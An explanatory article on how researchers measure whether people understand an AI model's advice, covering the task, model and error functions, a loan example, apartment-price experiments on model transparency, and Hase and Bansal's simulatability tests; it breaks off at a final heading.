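# How researchers measure whether people understand an AI model, and what each measure captures

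## What there is to understand about a model that gives advice

In many decisions that involve artificial intelligence, a model supplies a prediction or recommendation and a person decides what to do with it. For example, a judge sees a risk score before a bail hearing, or a loan officer sees an estimate of whether an applicant will repay. Researchers call this human-AI decision making. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) searched mainly conference proceedings from 2018 to 2021 and found more than 80 studies with human participants that met their criteria. Many such experiments test whether people understand the model that advises them, but "understand" can refer to several kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one without the others.

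Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The duty starts in December 2027 for one group of systems and in August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The article contains no test of whether an overseer can do these things.

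A loan application is one example. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that has studied how people and automated systems share the work of lending, describes the usual sequence. Algorithms, typically run by a credit bureau, turn an applicant's income, credit history, existing debts and repayment behaviour into a score. The bank feeds that score into an internal traffic-light model that calculates the risk of default, and a person then makes the decision. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a version in which a loan officer reviews the recommendation, considers exceptional circumstances such as a recent change of job, and approves or overrides it.

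### The true answer, the model's answer and the model's errors

Write *x* for one case, here one applicant's file, and suppose that only two answers are possible: the applicant will repay or will default. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, gave names to the functions of *x* that a person might know something about:

- The task decision boundary, *f*, maps each case to its true answer. For a loan, *f*(*x*) is "repay" if the applicant would in fact repay.
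- The model decision boundary, *g*, maps each case to the answer the model gives.
- Model error, *z*, marks the cases where the two differ: *z*(*x*) = 1 when *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*), and *z*(*x*) = 0 when *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*).

The word "boundary" comes from plotting each applicant as a dot, with income on one axis and debt on the other, and drawing a line that separates the people who would repay from the people who would default. That line is *f*. The model's line, *g*, is usually close to *f* because developers trained the model to approximate *f*. The dots that fall between the two lines are the model's errors.

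*z* records only whether the model is wrong, so it treats mistakes that hurt different people as the same. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University, who ran a field experiment with loan officers, distinguishes the borrower who gets a loan and then defaults from the qualified borrower whom the bank turns away. If the model recommended both decisions, *z*(*x*) = 1 in both cases.

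The true answer is also hard to obtain. When the officer decides, she can't yet know whether the applicant will repay, and if she refuses the loan, nobody ever finds out what would have happened. Experimenters therefore use past cases with recorded outcomes. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested risk scores for loans and for release before trial. For the pretrial data, they kept only defendants whom the courts had released, because only those defendants' records showed whether they had complied with the terms of release. Two applicants with identical files may also have different outcomes, in which case *f* is strictly a probability. Chen and colleagues treat the answer as fixed for simplicity but allow the probabilistic reading.

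A person has her own approximation of each of these functions, written *f*ᴴ, *g*ᴴ and *z*ᴴ, where H stands for "human." For the loan officer, *f*ᴴ(*x*) is her belief about whether this applicant will repay, *g*ᴴ(*x*) is her belief about what the model will recommend, and *z*ᴴ(*x*) is her belief about whether the recommendation is wrong. Researchers can't observe these beliefs directly, so they infer them from test answers. A score then measures how far, for example, *g*ᴴ is from *g*.

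Which approximation matters depends on what a person needs to do. A loan officer mainly needs *f*ᴴ to be close to *f*. *g* and especially *z* are more useful to a rejected applicant who wants to appeal and to an auditor who checks whether the bank's model complies with the law.

### One case and the whole model

An officer can be right about a single file but know little about the model in general. Local understanding concerns the one *x* in front of her, while global understanding concerns a whole function, such as knowing that the model refuses almost everyone with a recent missed payment, or that most of its errors fall on the self-employed. Most test questions are local, so a researcher who wants to make a global claim has to combine answers from many cases and hope that the cases are typical.

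People turn an explanation of one prediction into a belief about the whole model, often without noticing. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) cites earlier studies in which users did this. Its own interviews, with only nine people, used a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Participants generally read the explanations correctly. When they looked for something an explanation did not contain, they often made up a plausible answer, and further explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct it.

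### Whether the participant sees the prediction

Experiments differ in whether the participant sees the model's answer before responding. With the prediction shown, *g*ᴴ(*x*) equals *g*(*x*) automatically, since the officer can read the recommendation off the screen, though this may not help her predict the recommendation for the next file. She still has to judge whether the applicant will repay. With the prediction hidden, researchers can ask for the true answer or for the model's answer, and they must score the two against different answer keys. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) spells out that, for a loan model with a hidden output, the correct prediction is whatever the model put out. A participant who writes "refuse" because the applicant is a bad risk is marked wrong if the model approved him.

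*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports a house-price experiment with 236 participants. In the first block of houses, participants saw the AI's prediction and then estimated the true price. In the next block, they saw only the house and estimated both the true price and the AI's likely prediction. One group had received explanations in the form of ranges, which described how a house's features would have to change for the prediction to change. When the prediction was shown, this group came closer to the true price than the group without explanations. When it was not shown, the researchers found no significant difference between groups on either question.

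Röber and colleagues describe the gain in the opening block as better understanding of the model. But they measured that gain by comparing people's estimates with the true price, so it concerns *f*. On the one question directly about *g*, the explanations made no detectable difference.

Researchers can also combine the two arrangements in a single trial. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then chose again, which gives an unaided answer and an advised one for the same case.

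### Tasks people can already do, and explanations

How much a participant knows about *f* before the experiment starts depends on the task. Lai and colleagues sort tasks by where the true answers come from. In an emulation task, people supply the answers, for example by labelling a photograph "horse", and the developers train the model to reproduce such labels. In a discovery task, the answers come from a process outside human judgement, and people do not reliably know them. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is a discovery task. So is predicting whether a loan applicant will repay, because the true answer depends on the applicant's later payments rather than the loan officer's opinion.

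Language tasks include both types. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) classifies most question answering as emulation, and predicting how popular a message will become as discovery. Expertise alone does not determine a task's type. Lai and colleagues treat telling whether a heart rate is abnormal as emulation for a doctor, but finding prostate cancer in a scan as discovery even for a doctor. Chen and colleagues regard the two types as ends of a spectrum.

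The type of task limits what a test can measure. In a pure emulation task, everybody already has *f*ᴴ = *f*, so anyone paying attention can tell whether a prediction is wrong once they see it. A test on a single case can therefore measure only *g*ᴴ, and only while the prediction is hidden. In a discovery task, a participant may not know any of the three functions. This is one reason advice could help her, but it also makes her answers harder to interpret.

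Many experiments add an explanation, which is information about how the model reached its output. There are several common kinds. For a refused loan, a feature-importance explanation gives a weight to each item in the applicant's file, perhaps a large one to existing debt and a small one to the age of the account. An example-based explanation shows past applicants with similar files. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would flip the output, such as an income $10,000 higher. A rule-based explanation gives an if-then condition under which the model refuses. A natural-language explanation states the reasons in sentences, written by either a program or a human expert. All of these concern a single prediction. Researchers can also supply global information, such as the weight each feature carries across all applicants or the model's overall accuracy.

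Most of this is information about *g*. Similar past cases are a partial exception because they usually come with their actual outcomes. An officer who sees that four out of five similar applicants repaid also learns something about *f*. She can learn how common errors are from the model's overall accuracy, but not which files they are in.

### Why spotting an error and answering correctly become one act

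With two possible answers, any two of *f*, *g* and *z* give the third. Code "repay" as 1 and "default" as 0. Then

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) if *z*(*x*) = 0, and *f*(*x*) = 1 − *g*(*x*) if *z*(*x*) = 1.

If the model wrongly answers "repay", the applicant will default, because repaying and defaulting are the only two outcomes. Swapping *f* and *g* in the formula gives the model's answer from the truth and the error. The remaining combination, finding *z* from *f* and *g*, is the definition of *z*.

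Once the officer sees the model's recommendation, her decision about the applicant is also a judgment about the model. If she follows "approve", she is predicting that the applicant will repay and that the model is right, and if she overrides it, she is predicting a default and an error by the model. The number of files she decides correctly is therefore also the number on which she judges the model correctly. The errors she catches are the correct decisions she makes on files where the model was wrong.

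This depends on there being exactly two answers. If the bank sorted applicants into five risk grades, an officer who knew that the model's grade was wrong would still have four to choose from. When a model predicts prices, almost every prediction is off by some amount, so *z* would equal 1 nearly everywhere. Researchers measure the size of the error instead, as Röber and colleagues did. For models that write free text, Chen and colleagues say that the notions of model decision boundary and model error still need substantial work.

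### Three imagined participants

A model is right on 80 of 100 loan files, each of which has two possible answers. Three people take a test, each knowing one function perfectly and the other two not at all. Fay knows *f*, Gus knows *g*, and Zoe knows *z*. All three also know that the model is right more often than not, and they make the best use of what they know.

| Out of 100 cases | Fay (knows only *f*) | Gus (knows only *g*) | Zoe (knows only *z*) |
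|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer predicted correctly, prediction hidden | 80 | 100 | 50 |
| True answer given correctly, prediction shown | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Model errors caught (of 20) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Final answers that agree with the model | 80 | 100 | 80 |

Fay knows who will repay. When she has to guess the model's answer without seeing it, her best guess is the true answer, which matches the model's on the 80 files where the model is right. Once she sees the model's predictions, she ignores them and correctly says who will repay in every file.

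Gus can recite the model's output for every file, so he scores 100 when it is hidden and learns nothing from seeing it. He has no view of his own about who will repay. Following the model is more accurate than guessing at random, so he follows it every time and repeats all 20 of its mistakes.

Zoe knows which files the model gets wrong. While the prediction is hidden, she doesn't know the model's answer or the correct answer for any file, so she guesses and averages 50. When the prediction appears, she keeps it on the 80 files the model gets right, reverses it on the other 20, and gets a perfect score.

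When the researchers show the predictions, Fay and Zoe give the same answer on every file, so no statistic computed from those answers can distinguish them, however many cases the researchers add. If they hid the predictions, Fay would still score 100 on the true answers, but Zoe would drop to 50. This difference matters in practice because if the bank replaced its model with one that errs on other files, Fay would do as well as before, but Zoe's knowledge would no longer help her.

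Someone who knows nothing and accepts every recommendation would match Gus's results, getting 80 answers right, catching no errors and agreeing with the model 100 times. People's accuracy can therefore rise with advice just because the model is better than they are. Green and Chen's participants, laypeople recruited online, became more accurate under almost every way of presenting the risk score, but they did not adjust their reliance on the score to how well it performed.

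Real officers have a mix of these abilities. One who has no gift for judging applicants but has noticed that the model goes wrong on people who have just changed jobs has a little of Zoe's knowledge. In Lu's field experiment, the algorithm was right in most cases, and the gains came from a fairly small set of files on which the evaluators corrected it. The better decisions alone could not show whether the evaluators had judged the applicants well or the algorithm well. Lu argues that they had judged the algorithm well, because they were more likely to override it, and their overrides were more likely to help, when the factors behind its recommendation seemed to contradict one another. Letting them see those factors made them better at choosing when to disagree, without making them disagree much more often.

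## Four measures in one experiment on apartment prices

Most experiments collect only one or two of these scores, so it is hard to see whether doing well on one goes with doing well on another. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) compared several. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, most of whom estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with a model's help. They preregistered the experiments, which means they recorded their hypotheses before collecting any data.

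### The same predictions in four displays

The apartments came from sales on Manhattan's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015. Participants saw eight features of each: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number, called its coefficient, and adds up the results. One version used only two features:

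predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The other version kept these three numbers and added coefficients for the remaining six features. Both versions explained 82% of the variance in prices.

The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants saw its coefficients (a "clear" model) or only its output (a "black box"). This made four groups, and a fifth had no model. The researchers rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000 and used only ordinary apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models then gave the same prediction. For these apartments, the four groups therefore saw the same predictions and differed only in how the model was presented.

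The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited online. They practised on ten apartments, learning each one's actual price after guessing it. They then saw twelve new apartments without feedback. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom no matter how many bedrooms there are, so it overprices such apartments. Apartment 11 was a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms. Apartment 12, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The researchers put these two at the end because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

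### The four formulas

Here *m* is the model's prediction and *a* is the actual price. The participant's guess at the model's prediction is *u*ₘ, and her own estimate of the price, made after she sees *m*, is *u*ₐ. In the third experiment, each participant estimated the price twice, *u*₁ before seeing *m* and *u*₂ after.

Take an invented apartment with one bathroom and 900 square feet. The two-feature formula gives $990,000, which appears on the screen as $1,000,000. The apartment actually sold for $800,000. A participant first estimates $700,000, guesses that the model will predict $900,000, and after seeing its prediction settles on $850,000. (No real participant gave all of these answers, since the experiments that asked for *u*ₘ did not ask for *u*₁.)

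- Simulation error is |*m* − *u*ₘ|, here $100,000. She answers while the prediction is hidden, so this is the distance between *g*ᴴ and *g*.
- Deviation is |*m* − *u*ₐ|, here $150,000. It measures how closely she follows the model, which reflects *z*ᴴ, her belief about its error.
- Weight of advice is |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|, here 150,000 / 300,000 = 0.5. It is how far she moved as a share of the gap between her first estimate and the model's. It also reflects *z*ᴴ, but takes account of where she started.
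- Prediction error is |*a* − *u*ₐ|, here $50,000. This is the distance between *f*ᴴ and *f*, with the prediction shown.

If the apartment had sold for $1,000,000, her prediction error would have risen to $150,000 and the other three scores would not have changed. Only prediction error depends on the sale price, *a*, so we can't use the other measures to judge whether following the model was a good idea.

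Deviation is also ambiguous because a participant may end up close to the model either because its prediction changed her mind or because she already had a similar price in mind. Researchers use weight of advice to separate the two explanations. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's, so the researchers left those cases out. Because the formula uses absolute values, a participant who reacted to the advice by dropping from $700,000 to $550,000, away from the model, would also score 0.5.

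### Model error when the answer is a price

Chen and colleagues define their three concepts for classification. Two of them apply directly to prices, with *f*(*x*) as the actual price *a* and *g*(*x*) as the prediction *m*. The yes-or-no *z* does not, but a natural replacement is the signed error, *z* = *m* − *a*, which is +$200,000 for the invented apartment. Any two of the three quantities then give the third, as they did for loans, but only for someone who knows the size and direction of the error.

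The participant's final estimate implies a belief about this error. She saw $1,000,000 and answered $850,000, so she must think that the model is $150,000 too high. That makes *z*ᴴ = *m* − *u*ₐ, and

prediction error = |*a* − *u*ₐ| = |(*m* − *u*ₐ) − (*m* − *a*)| = |*z*ᴴ − *z*|.

So when the prediction is on the screen, her error about the price is also her error about the model's mistake. Deviation is |*z*ᴴ|, the size of the mistake she attributes to the model, regardless of the mistake the model actually made.

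In their survey of experiments, Chen and colleagues list this one as measuring all three concepts with the prediction shown. That is correct for the final estimates, but simulation error had to be measured while the prediction was still hidden, because participants were guessing what it would be.

### Easier to predict, but no more closely followed

The first experiment gave these averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

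| What participants saw | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, clear | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, clear | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers had predicted, the clear two-feature model was the easiest to simulate (*t*(994) = −12.06, *p* < 0.001, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference). Even so, $132,000 is a large error for people who could see the formula. Anyone who did the sum would have come within $50,000 of the rounded prediction, so many participants must have estimated by eye. The group that saw eight coefficients had the largest simulation error of the four, so showing people how the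 model works improved *g*ᴴ only for the two-feature model.

The researchers also expected people to follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the eight-feature black box. They found no significant difference in how far participants deviated from the model's predictions (*t*(994) = 0.67, *p* = 0.5). They had made the experiment large enough to detect a gap of $50,000. Participants with the clear two-feature model did report slightly more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

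Prediction error was much lower in the four groups with a model than in the group without one (*t*(1245) = 15.28, *p* < 0.001), and it varied little among those four (*F*(3, 994) = 2.43, *p* = 0.06). But participants would have done better by copying the model's prediction shown on the screen. Their average error would then have been about $165,000, based on the sale prices that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list.

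The model predicted a price of $1.5 million for apartment 12. People who saw the model's coefficients deviated less from that prediction than people with a black box (*F*(1, 994) = 8.81, *p* = 0.003). The effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation judging by the *F* value. The result went against the researchers' intuition that a clear model would make its mistakes easier to catch, though they had preregistered only that the groups would differ.

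A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided all the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere in the country. The clear two-feature model was again the easiest to simulate (*t*(594) = −10.41, *p* < 0.001), and deviation again did not differ significantly between it and the eight-feature black box (*t*(594) = 0.49, *p* = 0.626). This time the researchers had predicted that people would correct the model's prediction for apartment 12 less when they could see the coefficients, and the results supported this (*t*(594) = −4.16, *p* < 0.001).

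### Asking for an estimate first, and flagging the oddity

The third experiment introduced weight of advice. Its 1,000 participants priced all twelve apartments before hearing about a model, then went through them again with the model's predictions and revised their estimates.

The researchers chose this order because of a pilot in which people gave a first estimate, saw the model's prediction and revised, one apartment at a time. In that pilot, people with the clear two-feature model made first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions even before they saw them (*t*(239) = −3.42, *p* < 0.001). They had probably learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot from earlier apartments and applied them to new ones, so *g*ᴴ had influenced *f*ᴴ and *u*₁ was no longer an unaided estimate.

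Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box (*t*(819) = 1.27, *p* = 0.205). It also did not matter whether the researchers attributed the black-box predictions to a model or a "human expert".

The two groups in the main comparison differ in both the number of features and the visibility of the coefficients, so the comparison may hide the effect of either one. The appendix separates the two factors. In the first experiment, people who saw coefficients deviated slightly more from the model's predictions on the ordinary apartments than people who did not (*F*(1, 994) = 5.83, *p* = 0.016). In the third, visibility also affected weight of advice (*F*(1, 818) = 10.47, *p* = 0.001). The table doesn't give the direction of this effect, but the other reported statistics fit only if people who saw coefficients gave the model *more*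 weight. These were not the preregistered comparisons, and their results point in opposite directions, so they are weak evidence that people follow clear models either more or less, though they do make "no difference" too strong a summary.

The other change was that people with clear models now corrected the prediction for apartment 12 about as much as everyone else (*t*(798) = −0.19, *p* = 0.847). The researchers suggested two reasons. One is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimate with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen, and that guess was too high if they could simulate the model well. In the third, they saw their own earlier estimate instead. The other reason is information overload. People busy with coefficients may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three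 bathrooms, but in the third experiment they had already priced the apartment once and so had a chance to notice.

The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, removed the simulation step, which also removed the anchor. Everyone saw the two-feature model, either clear or as a black box. Two apartments were unusual, apartment 12 from before and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. For these two, half of each group saw a red message that pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account.

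Without the message, participants with the clear model priced the old apartment 12 at $1.43 million on average, against $1.32 million for those with the black box (*t*(393) = −3.65, *p* < 0.001). With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million (*p* = 0.996). For the smaller apartment, the clear-model and black-box groups averaged $1.03 million and $0.92 million without the message. With it, they averaged $0.89 million and $0.84 million, which was not a significant difference (*p* = 0.101).

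Since the gap reappeared without any simulation step, anchoring on one's own simulation can't be the whole explanation. Overload fits the results better, but the message included an instruction to adjust for the bathrooms as well as drawing attention to them. Two groups that follow the same instruction may end up at the same price, whatever had distracted one of them before. The final version acknowledges that the experiments did not measure what people were attending to or thinking, and that moving away from a bad prediction does not show that someone understood why it was bad.

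### When a small deviation is good

The researchers count a small deviation as a success on the ten ordinary apartments and as a failure on the two unusual ones. The formula is the same for both groups, but *z* differs. A participant does best when the mistake she attributes to the model matches its actual mistake, so the ideal deviation is |*z*|, which is zero only if the model is exactly right.

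The model's predictions were often far off for the ordinary apartments too. The researchers chose these apartments for their ordinary layouts but made sure they covered the usual range of model errors. One three-bedroom apartment sold for $2.53 million when the displayed prediction was $2.0 million. That $530,000 error is close in size to the one for apartment 11, where the displayed two-feature prediction was $551,000 too high. A participant who answered $2.4 million would have been within $130,000 of the sale price, but her $400,000 deviation from the prediction would have counted as a failure to follow the model when doing so was beneficial.

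The same thing happens with the averages. Someone who knew every sale price would have deviated by about $165,000 on average across these ten apartments, more than any of the four groups did, and so would have looked the least willing to take good advice.

The researchers' scoring can be defended because participants' own adjustments made them less accurate on average, so anyone who couldn't tell which predictions were bad was better off following the model. But deviation then measures whether people adopt a sensible overall policy, and people get no credit for knowing where that policy fails. Measures of appropriate reliance avoid this problem by accounting for whether the model was right in each case.

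### An apartment that never sold

The finding about visible coefficients has a different weakness. Apartment 12 does not exist, so it has no *a*, and neither *z* nor the prediction error can be calculated. The researchers are confident that the model overprices it, which is reasonable given three bathrooms in 726 square feet, but nobody can say by how much. An answer of $1.3 million might be a good correction or far too small a one. The first three experiments also didn't measure the direction of the correction, because they used the absolute deviation, which is the same for answers of $1.3 million and $1.7 million when the model predicts $1.5 million. The fourth experiment therefore used the signed difference, *u*ₐ − *m*.

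Apartment 11 sold for $649,000. In the first experiment, people who had a model made predictions closer to that price than the model's own, but further from it than those of people who had no model (*t*(1245) = −7.99, *p* < 0.001). Those who saw the model's coefficients had larger prediction errors than those with a black box (*F*(1, 994) = 31.98, *p* < 0.001). The same was true in the second experiment (*F*(1, 594) = 7.16, *p* = 0.008).

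Yet the deviations on apartment 11 showed no significant difference between clear and black-box models in either experiment. This may be because absolute deviation ignores whether a participant went above or below the model's prediction. If the model predicts $1.2 million, answers of $1.3 million and $1.1 million have the same deviation, but the first is $200,000 further from the true price. If people with clear models went above the prediction more often, or people with black boxes went below it more often, prediction error would differ between the groups, but absolute deviation might not.

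So apartment 11, which has a real price, supports the claim that visible coefficients can make people worse at correcting a model. But this evidence comes from only one apartment, which both experiments used.

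## Predicting what a classifier will say about film reviews and incomes

In the apartment experiment, someone who knew every sale price but nothing about the model could have guessed that the model would predict those prices. On the ordinary apartments, her simulation error would have been smaller than that of three of the four groups that worked with the model. So people may guess *g* well because they know *f*. In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal of the University of North Carolina ran an experiment with film reviews and income records that was meant to separate knowledge of *g* from knowledge of *f*. It also dealt with the problem that an explanation can reveal the output people are supposed to predict.

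### Two tests proposed in 2017

The tests they used go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, who observed that researchers mostly judged whether a model was interpretable by "you'll know it when you see it". Watching doctors make real diagnoses with a model's help would be strong evidence, but it is expensive. They therefore also proposed simpler tasks that laypeople could do, including these two:

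- In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is true.
- In counterfactual simulation, she gets an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

Both are questions about *g*. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to judge an explanation without regard to whether the prediction it explained was correct.

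Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, ran an early version of this test with 1,000 people. Participants computed a model's output by hand for one input, then gave the output for a slightly changed input. The data were meaningless numbers, so participants could not guess from experience. Of the 930 people whose answers the researchers kept, 77% computed the first output correctly for a decision tree and 60% for a small neural network. On the changed input, accuracy for the neural network fell to 54%, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, wrote that to their knowledge nobody had measured counterfactual simulation for machine learning models. Slack and colleagues had come close, but their participants could see the whole model, so the study tested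 whether people can carry out a calculation rather than whether an explanation helps.

### Explanations that reveal the output

In forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim described it, participants predict a model's output for an input after seeing the explanation for that same input. With many explanation methods, this makes the task trivial. One of Hase and Bansal's screenshots shows an explanation for a review that calls a film "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". The explanation gives weights for five words: "look" (+0.15), "best" (+0.10), "teenagers" (−0.08), "they" (−0.12) and "cynical" (−0.18). These add up to −0.13, and adding a baseline of 0.54 gives a total of 0.41. A total below 0.5 means "negative", which was the model's output, although the review's true label is positive. A participant who saw this explanation could predict the output just by reading the last line.

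Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that tested people on the same inputs that had been explained to them. In their own forward test, they explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. In their counterfactual test, participants could still see the explanation, but it was for the original input, whose output they already knew.

Researchers can also handle the problem in the analysis. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), a follow-up from the same group, used a language model as the test-taker and checked whether it could predict the output from the explanation alone. The researchers separated the items where it could from those where it couldn't, measured how much the explanation improved the model's predictions in each set, and averaged the two results with equal weight.

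### The experiment phase by phase

Hase and Bansal trained two small neural networks of a kind that is now dated. One classified single-sentence excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative and was right on 80.93% of its test excerpts. The other predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year and was right 83.49% of the time. Classifying the reviews is close to an emulation task, since a reader can usually tell whether a critic liked a film. Predicting income is a discovery task, though people have some intuition about it.

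Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME approximates the model near one input by a weighted sum, as in the teenage-boys example. Students saw five words or fields with their weights, and the total.
- Anchor gives a rule: while certain words or values are present, the model will very probably give the same output.
- The prototype method shows the most similar known case, with up to six features that matter for the match. It comes from a separate network that classifies each input by its nearest prototype and was nearly as accurate as the original (80.64% on reviews, 81.90% on incomes).
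- The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that end in an input with the opposite output.
- The composite combines all four.

The researchers recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They excluded two for low scores on a screening test and one for finishing far too quickly, which left 29, the number given in Hase and Bansal's conference slides. Ten students took a second test with new data and a new kind of explanation, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

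The forward test had four phases:

1. The student studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's output.
2. Without looking back at them, she predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. She studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. She predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again.

The gain from explanations is a student's accuracy in phase 4 minus their accuracy in phase 2. Students had to answer every item, because if they could skip some, a method that helped with only a few easy cases could score well.

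The counterfactual test had two rounds. In the first, the student saw up to 32 inputs, each with its true label, the model's output and an altered version. She then predicted the model's output for each altered version. The second round added an explanation of each original output. A program made the altered versions by replacing a few words in a review with words that have similar uses, or by changing one to three fields of an income record. The model's output stayed the same in half the cases, so a student who always repeated the original output would score 50%.

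In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, participants come up with the change themselves. Hase and Bansal gave participants a ready-made change and had them predict its effect, because this is easier to run at scale. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) returned to the older version, with participants changing an attribute themselves to get a different prediction.

### Why half the items were model errors

Like Fay, the imagined participant who knew only *f*, a student who could tell the sentiment of every excerpt would match the film-review model about 81% of the time just by giving the true label. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing equal numbers of four kinds of item. In a test with 32 items, she would do as follows:

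| Number of items | True label | Model's output | Her answer | Matches the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | positive | positive | positive | yes |
| 8 | negative | negative | negative | yes |
| 8 | negative | positive | negative | no |
| 8 | positive | negative | positive | no |

She matches the model on 16 of 32 items, or 50%, the same as she would expect from tossing a coin. The chance that the model answered "positive" is one half whatever an item's true label, so knowing *f* doesn't help her predict *g*.

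However, the balancing controls only for the true label, which students do not know for every item. They have their own *f*ᴴ, which may be wrong on the same items as the model. A student who believes that education raises income will probably misjudge a well-educated person with a low income. A model trained on records in which educated people mostly earn more may make the same mistake, and then the student's wrong answer about the income counts as a correct prediction of the model. This may partly explain why students averaged about 70% in the forward tests before they saw any explanations, though they had also studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour. Subtracting the first-round score should remove most of this effect from the measured gain.

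Balancing makes the test unlike normal use, because the film-review model is wrong on 50% of the test excerpts but only 19% of excerpts in general. Suppose one student correctly predicts the model's output on 90% of the items the model gets right and 40% of the items it gets wrong, while another predicts 70% of both correctly. The first would score 65% in the balanced test and about 80% on a normal mix of excerpts, while the second would score 70% on either. An explanation could therefore raise scores in the balanced test and make people worse at predicting the model in practice. Readers could work out the score for any mix if accuracy were reported separately for the model's right and wrong answers, but Hase and Bansal's main results combine the two. The students also knew about the balancing, since they had to show in a screening test that they understood it, whereas a real user would not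 expect a model to be wrong half the time.

Researchers can also separate *f* from *g* by keeping ordinary items and choosing a bad model. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) trained a question-answering model to pick the first place in a passage where the last word of the question appears, which is rarely the right answer. Without explanations, people asked to predict this model gave its answer 16% of the time and the true answer 48% of the time. They kept answering the question itself, even though they saw the model's answer after every item. When the researchers highlighted the ten words that mattered most to the model, people predicted its answer 58% or 69% of the time, depending on how the highlights were calculated. The method that did worse here did better with a good model (84% against 79%), so which explanation looked better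 depended on how far the model's answers were from people's own. But these highlights were on the tested passages, and may have shown people where the model's answer was. González and colleagues argue that showing only ten words controls for this, but this model picks a single word, so ten highlighted words narrow the choice a great deal.

### What the students gained

The table shows average accuracy before explanations and the change after them, in percentage points, with the half-width of the 95% confidence interval. The first two columns group the responses by data, and the last two group the same responses by type of test.

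| | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
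| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only two of the twenty changes are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. LIME helped with incomes (*p* = .014) and prototypes helped in the counterfactual tests (*p* = .032).

The first result is a single figure for forward and counterfactual simulation combined. Hase and Bansal describe it as an improvement in both, but it would be the same if LIME had helped a lot in one and hardly at all in the other. The prototype result likewise combines reviews and incomes.

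Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite had the highest average ratings on both kinds of data, yet the composite raised accuracy on incomes by only a third of a point. Hase and Bansal then checked whether students who rated an explanation highly were more often right about the altered version of that input. They estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for incomes. They found no evidence that ratings predict correct answers, but acknowledge that these intervals are consistent with a modest relationship.

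### A review where explanations helped and one where they did not

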